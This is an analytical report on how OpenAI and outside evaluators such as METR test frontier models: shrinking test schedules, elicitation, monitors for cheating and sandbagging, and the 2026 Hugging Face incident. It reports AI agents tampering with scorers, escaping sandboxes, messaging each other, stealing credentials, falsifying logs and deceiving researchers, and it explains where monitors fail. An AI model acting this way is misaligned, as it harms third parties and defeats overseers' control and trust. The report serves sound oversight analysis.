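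In May 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant ChatGPT's default model and designed it to draw on more of a user's context. According to company figures reported in Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), it made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in fields such as medicine and law. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

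For the second figure, OpenAI used complaints to find conversations where the model had been wrong, then checked whether the new model did better. This is a safer way to use feedback than the one it tried in April 2025. But these figures measure only factual accuracy. OpenAI had found in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, so a model that uses more information about a person needs a separate test for flattery.

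## How much time evaluators get

The testers who doubted HH could probably have compared it with the old version within days. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon can take much longer. On 11 April 2025, about two weeks before the HH launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days.

Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a ZDNET article, describes the newspaper's eight sources as OpenAI employees and outside testers. Testers had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Evaluators of recent models sometimes had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The sources blamed competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. One of them had worked on testing o3, a model OpenAI was about to release that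 reasons in writing before it answers. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," this person said, as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

GPT-4's testers seem to have needed much of their six months. One person familiar with the work said that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Andrew White, a chemical engineer on the testing team, got the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He then connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to make the compound. The Financial Times (2023) reported that findings like these allowed OpenAI to keep such results out of the wider release.

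The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair. Six months covered the whole testing campaign, while "less than a week" may have been one tester's share of a longer one. GPT-4's testers also had to work out what to ask, and later testers could reuse their questions. But *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* reports that its sources also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, which reused questions do not explain.

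### Tests on other versions of the model

A former technical employee objected that testers worked on checkpoints of models that OpenAI kept developing before release. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI replied that these checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

If so, OpenAI could confirm it by repeating only a sample of the tests on the final version. Testing checkpoints also gives evaluators more time with the model, because they can start earlier. Apollo Research has complained of the opposite problem, that outsiders often first see a model shortly before its release. A lab can answer both complaints by giving evaluators a checkpoint early and the final version before launch, as OpenAI says it did with o3. But in its April 2025 system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI described METR's work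 as an evaluation of "earlier checkpoints".

OpenAI had also promised a more demanding test for misuse. In *fine-tuning*, a lab trains a copy of the model further on specialist material, such as biology, to estimate what a determined group could do with it. This requires special datasets and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, for instance, OpenAI gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

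OpenAI answered that there was no agreed requirement for procedures like fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. Even if that is true, leaving out a test can do more damage than shortening one. Without fine-tuning, testers see only what the model does as the lab built it and have to guess how much more someone could train it to do.

### A week for GPT-4o

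Testing time had fallen far below GPT-4's six months well before o3. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for the original GPT-4o, released that May, into one week. The article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, draws on three anonymous insiders and a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests.

According to insiders, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and some safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. The company invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one insider said. Many employees were dismayed by the haste but expected the model to pass. The Post does not report that anyone had found the model dangerous.

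OpenAI's representative confirmed that the tests had taken a single week. The representative said that this was enough time to complete them, but called the timing "squeezed" and said that this was "just not the best way to do it". A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful and said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

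The representative also described plans that the insiders did not mention. In April, the team had agreed on a fallback with the company's leaders, including Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and had evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so testing could start as soon as the model arrived.

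So OpenAI had fixed the launch date but not which version it would launch, and a bad result could still have changed that choice. But the plan only covered dangers the testers could recognise within a week. The team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse them.

Broader complaints from two former employees are weaker evidence about that week. William Saunders described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, but he had resigned in February 2024, before the tests. Jan Leike resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he had led a different safety team.

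Together, the later Raine and Carrier lawsuits go further than any of these people did, alleging that Altman himself moved the launch forward and overruled his safety team. The Post's sources said that leaders had set the date, but not that Altman had abandoned a later one or that a safety team had asked him to stop.

Even if the plaintiffs prove the rush, they will have to connect it to the harm. The tests the Post described were for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Several more weeks of testing for those risks would probably not have revealed how GPT-4o would treat a suicidal teenager over months of conversation. The plaintiffs' case would be stronger if they could show that OpenAI had shortened or dropped a test of that behavior.

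### What evaluators' records show

Outside evaluators have published some details of their schedules. The most precise are in METR's log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI said the second checkpoint was final. A day later, it warned METR that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun the tests.

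METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November, so the draft can have included only about two days of results METR collected after the warning. METR could add more before publishing the report on 19 November.

Other records are less complete. Lucas Sato of METR said in an online discussion that METR shared an interim report on GPT-5 with OpenAI on 1 August 2025, six days before the release, but he did not say when the work had started. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after the model's release. That June, METR listed what OpenAI had given it for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not say for how long.

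| Model | Evaluator | Time | Version | Other access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | Some of OpenAI's internal results |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | Apollo Research, Pattern Labs | Not given | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | None mentioned |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Not given | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | An early version of the safeguards |
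| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Not given; interim report six days before release | GPT-5-thinking | Reasoning traces; answers to a checklist about the model |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | Early and final checkpoints | Reasoning traces; answers to a checklist |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | METR | About a month from the date of Anthropic's report to METR's review | Review of the report | Unredacted report |
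| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not given | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Raw reasoning; answers to a questionnaire |

Both testing periods in the table lasted about two weeks. METR had less time with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, when it received an earlier checkpoint a week before release. These records support the Financial Times' claim that outside testers had days rather than months, although METR had longer with o3 than the testers in the article who had the least time.

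These sources do not show whether evaluation periods have become longer or shorter since 2025. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic and dated 22 September 2026, but does not give its length. METR's access to OpenAI's models has clearly improved in other respects. For o3, it tested earlier versions and had some of OpenAI's internal results, whereas for GPT-5.6 Sol it had the final version and could read the model's unedited reasoning.

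### What more time buys

An evaluator's first job is *elicitation*, finding the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability. The tools usually include a scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and work through a long task. METR measures ability by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's standard scaffold, but METR's preliminary estimate with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold was less than an hour.

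An evaluator with time to try only Codex would thus have reported less than 40% of what the model could do. Another scaffold might have elicited more from the model than METR's did. METR wrote that it was "not able to complete a perfect apples-to-apples comparison during our assessment". It blamed its infrastructure rather than the schedule, although more time might have let it fix the infrastructure.

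Evaluation time matters because safety decisions usually depend on what a model cannot do. A short test can show that a model can do something, but to rule out greater capabilities, evaluators need to have tried hard to elicit them and failed. In 2024, METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had evaluated, but "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

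*OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, a reworded TechCrunch article from All Global News, reports that METR again described its time with o3 as short and its scaffolds as simple. METR expected a longer evaluation to be more thorough. It did not mean that it had less time with o3 than with o1.

Once the tools work, evaluators have to repeat the tests. On one task, METR asked o3 to make a program run faster, and in 5 of 24 attempts the model tampered with the code that measured its score. At that rate, evaluators would miss the cheating 79% of the time if they ran a single attempt, and about 10% of the time if they ran ten. But they can run many attempts at once, so a lab that gives them enough computing power can make up for some of the lost days.

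Human review of the results is harder to speed up. METR used an AI monitor to look for cheating in 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs. The monitor flagged 27, and people who read them decided that 14 involved real cheating. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the model's estimated time horizon by about an hour, from 3 hours 48 minutes. METR's staff also read many of an earlier checkpoint's failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

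METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it treated cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. A few more weeks might have let it replace the tasks that the model had exploited.

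If testers find something dangerous, the lab also needs time to fix it and test the repaired model. A problem found two months into GPT-4's testing left four months for this work. If a lab finds the problem on the last day of a two-week test, it must postpone the launch, release an older version, or launch and hope the repair works.

Much of this work has to happen in sequence, because evaluators need to see why a model failed before they can improve their tools. If it takes three days to run the tests, read the results and change the scaffold, they can complete four rounds in two weeks and about 60 in six months. Evaluators will usually learn less from later rounds than from early ones, so six months is not 15 times as useful as two weeks. But four rounds may be too few for a model that works differently from its predecessors. Testers may need weeks just to learn how to test it, and the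 lab may already be selling it by then.

### Faster tests and smaller updates

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had become more efficient by automating tests. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Some tests do not require months. In the o3 system card, OpenAI described automatic graders that checked whether the model refused harmful requests and resisted jailbreaks. Another test consisted of about 4,000 factual questions. Automation also saved METR a great deal of reading, since its monitor narrowed 385 runs to 27. The monitor caught 95% of a set of known examples of cheating by other models.

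The monitor was worse at detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. It had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, but all seven GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs it flagged for sandbagging were false alarms. Nobody knows how often it would catch new kinds of deception.

Automation also speeds up only part of the process. Suppose a six-month campaign consists of four months running tests and two months reading results, fixing faults and retesting. If automation makes the tests run 20 times as fast, they will take six days, but the whole campaign will still take more than two months. To finish in two weeks, the lab would also have to cut the time spent on human work by about 85%.

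Automated tests can also become too easy. In early 2026, Anthropic's models did so well on its automated tests of autonomy that the company learned little from them anymore. It then relied on a survey of 16 of its staff to judge the risks of automated research, according to a review by METR (2026).

Labs can also argue that a model needs less testing if it is only slightly better than one they have already examined. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. METR similarly treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a small step beyond GPT-5, relying partly on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified.

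This is sensible for dangerous abilities. If thorough tests have shown that one model cannot help make a weapon, and its successor is no better at anything relevant, the lab would learn little from repeating every test. But ten updates that each make a model 15% more capable will together make it about four times as capable, so a lab needs to compare each model with the last one it tested thoroughly as well as with the one before.

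The argument is weaker for behaviour because, as HH showed, a small update to a model that a lab has tested many times can still introduce a bad habit.

METR also tried to reduce the need for constant retesting by forecasting. In November 2025, it projected that OpenAI's models would have a time horizon of at most about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, unless progress broke from its trend. But when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could not get a reliable measurement. It relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on other scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. That conclusion may well be right, but METR was using the trend in place of the measurement that should have tested the trend.

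More time would not solve every problem. Apollo Research reportedly got no meaningful results from Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often recognised it was being tested. METR worries that future models may learn during training to hide bad behaviour from monitors, a possibility it called "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation". Even with six months to test the finished model, evaluators would need deep access to a lab's internal systems to check for this.

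### When a short test becomes an override

Giving evaluators little time to test a model, like giving raters a short timer, does not in itself override their feedback. If GPT-4o's testers found nothing alarming in their week, the managers who launched it had no finding to override.

The case is less clear if an evaluator reports having had too little time to rule out a danger. METR's statement about o1-preview came close to this, although METR did not blame the schedule or ask OpenAI to wait. A lab that launches after such a report may be ignoring a warning that it has too little evidence of safety, though the report is not itself evidence of harm. Whether the lab has to wait depends on whether its own rules require it to show that the danger is absent.

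The evidence of commercial pressure is stronger for GPT-4o's original launch than for the HH update, because OpenAI's leaders chose the launch date before testing began. A company may set a date for ordinary reasons, such as coordinating engineers and preparing servers, but this date stayed fixed while the preparedness team waited for the model, so any delay in finishing the model would have left less time for testing. A lab could avoid this by scheduling the launch for a set number of days after evaluators receive the final version.

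## Warnings that managers overruled

OpenAI's managers had no known finding to overrule when they launched GPT-4o in 2024. In 2026, OpenAI employees objected to how the company was testing its newest models, and executives reportedly responded by citing the release schedule.

### The emails about monitoring

Frenkel and colleagues reported in the New York Times on 29 September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests, months before some of those models attacked other organisations that July.

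According to DT Next's reprint of the article, the executives answered the employees that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols.

The executives read the employees' complaint, answered it and went ahead, although the article's opening says they ignored the employees. If their answer was as reported, they clearly overruled the employees. They cited a deadline, and the reporters don't mention them claiming that the monitoring was good enough. Their answer is also better evidence of motive than anything known about the April 2025 update, because they gave it when they made the decision.

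The reporters paraphrase the answer and do not name the executives who gave it. OpenAI employees told the reporters that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the everyday security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved, but this does not show that Brockman or Stuckey wrote the reply. The newspaper attributes the warnings to messages its reporters saw but gives no separate source for the answer. It calls the correspondence "exchanges", so the answer was probably in writing too.

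The article also does not say what the employees wanted OpenAI to do. They may have asked for a person to watch every test, for better software, or only for someone to look into the problem.

A company spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that OpenAI took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The article quotes no denial of the exchange. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The lawsuit gives OpenAI's defenders a reason to distrust the article's framing, but it would not explain the messages.

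The reported reason for wanting fast tests was the release, although an executive could have believed they were good for safety, since OpenAI uses them to decide which safeguards a model needs. A manager concerned mainly with safety could have delayed the release and had both the results and the monitoring.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as *agents*, which can carry out long tasks on their own, and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were not supposed to be able to reach the internet, but OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they got past its controls. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

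The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. On 19 July, agents also read 956 secrets, such as login credentials, stored in OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

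The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

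### Signs that staff had already seen

The two employees had warned about monitoring in general. By July, other staff had seen agents misbehave, as OpenAI's technical report acknowledges.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
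| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | More suspicious activity linked to the same service | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Despite the repairs in early July, agents had reached the internet again by the first minutes of 8 July, about three days before they broke into Hugging Face.

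OpenAI was slow to realise what had happened. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

The available evidence does not show that the decision of 27 June was an override. The on-call staff investigated the alert themselves and judged that the test could continue. OpenAI does not mention anyone who asked them to stop it, or any deadline that influenced them. They may simply have made a mistake. It is also unclear who approved restarting the tests on 7 July and whether anyone objected.

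Poor communication made such mistakes more likely. When OpenAI repaired the service on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that agents were using it to communicate. An internal team had seen agents doing so in May, and responders had found it again on 27 June. Someone who knew about the repair and both earlier findings would have had a much stronger case for keeping the tests closed.

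OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but adds that it has the benefit of hindsight. That caveat is fair for an ambiguous log entry in May but less convincing for July, when OpenAI already knew that agents had taken control of one of its services and still restarted the tests within two days.

### Whether more monitoring would have prevented it

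OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitoring software checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works, along with its actions, for signs of cheating or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI had similar software before July, but had focused it on agents that helped its staff write code, not on research tests. The company's own account supports the two employees' complaint on this point.

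A day's notice would have been enough if OpenAI had responded as quickly as it did on 19 July, when staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. But it would not have helped if staff had responded as they did on 27 June, when they had an accurate alert two weeks before the attack and let the test continue.

Stopping that one test might not have prevented the attack either, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests launched on or after 7 July. OpenAI would have had to suspend all tests of this kind until it understood what the agents were doing. More monitoring could have helped justify such a suspension, but someone would still have had to order it.

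OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most serious alerts. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. Under this rule, staff should have paused the test on 27 June if the alert was serious enough to qualify. The rule also protects a junior employee who pauses an expensive test, because they no longer have to prove that something terrible was about to happen.

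But strict rules can create a lot of work if false alarms are common. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the July tests. Suppose a monitor raised a serious alert for 1% of 20,000 harmless agents. Staff would have to investigate 200 false alarms, which would take 100 hours at 30 minutes each. A lab in a hurry could avoid this work by making its monitor less sensitive. Release pressure would then weaken the monitoring again, without any warning for a manager to overrule.

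OpenAI's estimate of how well its monitor would have worked is also open to doubt. The company made the estimate after the attack, when it knew what to look for. METR did not check it, because OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were outside the scope of METR's work. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Its independence was somewhat limited, since OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but admits that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced its judgment calls in drafting.

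The agents also falsified parts of the record of their actions. METR found this in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, but OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if a log accurately recorded what an agent appeared to do while the computer did something else. A monitor that read only the agent's apparent actions could then miss the deception. Reading the agent's reasoning as well would improve the chance of catching it, since the agents wrote openly about trying to deceive the scorer.

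In September, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet, which contributed to a pause in training. DT Next reports that a review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed. It does not say whether these happened before or after OpenAI expanded its monitoring, so they may not be failures of the expanded monitoring.

Other measures might have prevented the attack even without better monitoring. OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks, which would have given agents less reason to cheat. It could also have told them more clearly to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, agents attacked systems outside the test less than 1% as often when OpenAI used the instructions and software from Codex, its coding product.

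Another cause was that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents in training for getting around the limits of a task, which taught them to do it again. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued goals their developers did not intend) as a failure of security.

Monitoring combined with a duty to stop would probably have prevented this attack. Without knowing what the employees asked for, it is impossible to judge whether granting their request would have prevented it. Weekly reports on test activity would have done much less than alerts that could shut down a test.

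The measures might not have delayed a release for long. OpenAI was running its expanded monitoring on at least some tests by 26 August, 37 days after it discovered the link to Hugging Face. The company was responding to an emergency and building on an existing system, so the work might normally take longer. But the timing suggests that the executives were weighing monitoring against a delay of weeks or perhaps a few months, and OpenAI could have done some of the work while training continued.

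### Complaints about security since 2022

Before the two employees spoke up, others had told OpenAI's leaders that the company was moving too fast to be secure. Five people told Reuters that these warnings began before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and that staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board (*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, NDTV's reprint of the November 2026 Reuters article).

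Those staff feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily learn about OpenAI's technology. Anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. In 2023, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company. He shared it with some board members later that year, after an outsider had broken in and taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels that the whole company could read.

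Three people made a complaint to Reuters that bears more directly on the Hugging Face attack. They said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the company did not always test the changes for security problems. The three were mainly worried about outsiders breaking in. Although the July incident involved models getting out, a regular review might have found weaknesses relevant to both problems.

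OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and faces an unusual number of attacks. It also said it keeps its most sensitive work in separate places with strict access controls and now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one person, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to infrastructure security in August. That is a substantial response, but it also suggests that OpenAI already had people who could do this work and had given them other priorities.

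Some staff concluded from their talks with management that keeping pace with Google and Anthropic mattered more to the company than security. This is weaker evidence of motive than the executives' answer about the release date, because the staff inferred the priority from managers' responses, which they heard firsthand or from people who were there. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. He was describing the industry, and his post does not identify a warning that managers rejected for this reason.

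Managers may also have had a better reason to resist, since locked-down systems make it harder for researchers to learn from each other. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to keep a fairly open culture because they thought it led to breakthroughs. A university laboratory with no customers might make the same choice, so the years-long record is consistent with commercial pressure but does not prove it.

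Security researchers outside the company also described a reluctance to listen. In July, the firm Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's internal systems and reported it. According to DT Next, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone so far to make their point. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a bug to OpenAI that could expose a user's private chats on a compromised device. The report made no progress until the foundation's Patrick Wardle contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who were all responsive. OpenAI then fixed the bug and paid $500. Nobody involved mentioned a release date or a competitor, and the delay apparently came from a slow reporting system.

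### The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed

Tomek Korbak worked on the kind of monitoring that OpenAI now relies on. In a post on 8 October 2026, he wrote that he had been warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI had dismissed him, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang the week before, and he believes his warnings were the reason.

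If he is right about the technical problem, it weakens OpenAI's main assurance about future tests. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is little use if the reasoning becomes unreadable or no longer reflects what the model is doing. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that Korbak had worked to find the cause of a drop in monitorability in models of the Astra class, OpenAI's newest. So OpenAI had at least assigned someone to study the problem. Korbak's post does not name a test or release that managers approved against his advice.

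The three and OpenAI disagree about the dismissals. Korbak says the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Talking to METR was part of his job, since he was OpenAI's main technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni, who also worked on that investigation, says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He denies sharing company secrets.

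Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she replied that she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only when dealing with outside evaluators. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with their letter's recommendations and denied that the company fires people for raising concerns.

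Both sides have an interest in their own version. The former employees made their claims under their own names, which gives them more to lose than an anonymous source, but they are also defending their reputations. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish without exposing the information it wants to protect. A company can agree with a warning and still dismiss the person who gave it for breaking a rule, or it can use the rule as a pretext to dismiss someone it wants gone. Records of how OpenAI treated others who broke the same rules would help show which happened here.

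The three also warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The dismissals could have this effect even if they were justified, because the remaining staff do not know exactly what the three did wrong. Employees who think a conversation with METR could get them fired may keep their concerns to themselves.

### Deadlines, disagreements and mistakes

These cases differ in how directly they connect a decision to money or competition.

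| Warning | Response | Commercial reason | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor monitoring of models under test | Executives went ahead with the tests | Stated: to release on time | Messages seen by the Times; two unnamed employees |
| Misbehaving agents, May to July 2026 | On-call staff let one test continue; OpenAI resumed others after repairs | None mentioned | OpenAI's technical report |
| Weak security since before late 2022 | Too little action for years, according to staff | Inferred by staff: rivalry with Google and Anthropic | Five unnamed people; OpenAI's reply |
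| Loss of the ability to monitor agents' reasoning | OpenAI studied the problem; it later dismissed Korbak | None mentioned | Korbak's public statements |

The only mention of a deadline is in the executives' answer to the two employees, and they did not mention a rival, although a company may set a deadline with its rivals in mind. In the same article, Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security said OpenAI seemed more focused on "beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". He is an outsider interpreting the results, so his comment does not strengthen the link to competition.

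The deadline also does not explain the attack well. OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was comparable in scale, also took part but played a smaller role. The prototype had no launch date to meet, yet OpenAI failed to monitor it well enough, which suggests that weak monitoring was the company's normal practice in research rather than a shortcut executives took to release one product on time.

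Commercial pressure could still have shaped that practice. Engineers rushing to finish the next product have less time to build monitoring, including for models the company will never sell. If this happened, the emails record one occasion when executives defended a choice that they or others had been making for years. But a research group can also neglect monitoring because it finds the work dull or because nothing has gone wrong yet.

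The executives may have disagreed with the employees about the risk, thinking before the summer that OpenAI's isolated environment was secure enough to make close monitoring unnecessary. The agents escaped partly through previously unknown security flaws, and OpenAI says it designed its controls for the threat as it understood it at the time. The employees wrote months before July, so the executives probably answered before most of the signs of trouble appeared. Their belief would have been much harder to defend after late May, when agents were reaching the internet without permission.

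However, an executive who thought the environment was secure could have said so. A reply about the release date does not explain why the employees were wrong, and it gives them nothing to check. The case that this was an override is stronger if the full messages discuss only the deadline than if they include a technical argument that the reporters left out.

Weak procedures explain the later events better. OpenAI has promised to clarify who may pause or end a test and who must approve restarting it, which implies this was unclear before. It has also promised to decide in advance which behaviour staff must report to senior people. With rules like these, the people who saw the agents' messages in May would have known whom to tell, and the leaders repairing the service in July would have been more likely to hear about it.

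Similar incidents at other labs are another reason not to blame a single reply for the whole incident. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked other systems. If this can happen without executives dismissing a warning about monitoring, treating the two employees better may not have been enough to prevent it. But those companies compete in the same market and may have neglected the same precautions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, blamed "very bad security" and sloppy training, and thought other labs were not much better.

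All the warnings in the table concern OpenAI, so they cannot show whether managers at other labs respond to their staff any better. OpenAI has also published a detailed technical report, which makes its mistakes easier to see than those of a lab that discloses little.

More of the correspondence may become public. Sabin reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. The date of the two employees' emails would show how much the executives could have known about the agents' behaviour, and the text would show which measures the employees wanted. The reply might show whether anyone had considered delaying the release to put those measures in place.

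## Findings that delayed or stopped a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its most capable model, because the model had fallen short in safety tests. The next day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had, within the previous few months, answered employees' complaints about monitoring by citing a release schedule.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

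OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model did not follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things outside the tasks they had set. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* adds that Astra could keep pursuing a task, or use outside tools, without permission.

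Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said it did not reliably stay within its scope and authorisation and did not communicate well enough with users about the work it had done.

Suppose someone asks an agent to update a sales report, but the agent doesn't have access to one of the databases. It might find a colleague's password in an old file and use it. If it then reports only that the figures are up to date, the user won't know that anything went wrong.

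Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. For example, an agent might be given 100 tasks, each with one obstacle, and be able to get round 80 of the obstacles legitimately and the other 20 only by breaking a rule. An agent that always gives up would break no rules but finish nothing, while one that never gives up would finish all 100 tasks but break a rule in 20 of them. A lab that counted only finished tasks would prefer the agent that never gives up. The ideal agent would finish 80 tasks without breaking any rules, but it would have to tell the two kinds of obstacle apart.

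OpenAI already had tests for these faults, whereas it had none for flattery in April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, has sections on obeying restrictions and avoiding deception. One test checks whether the model respects warnings, and another uses a broken search tool. OpenAI probably ran similar tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, but Jain's statement included no scores or passing mark.

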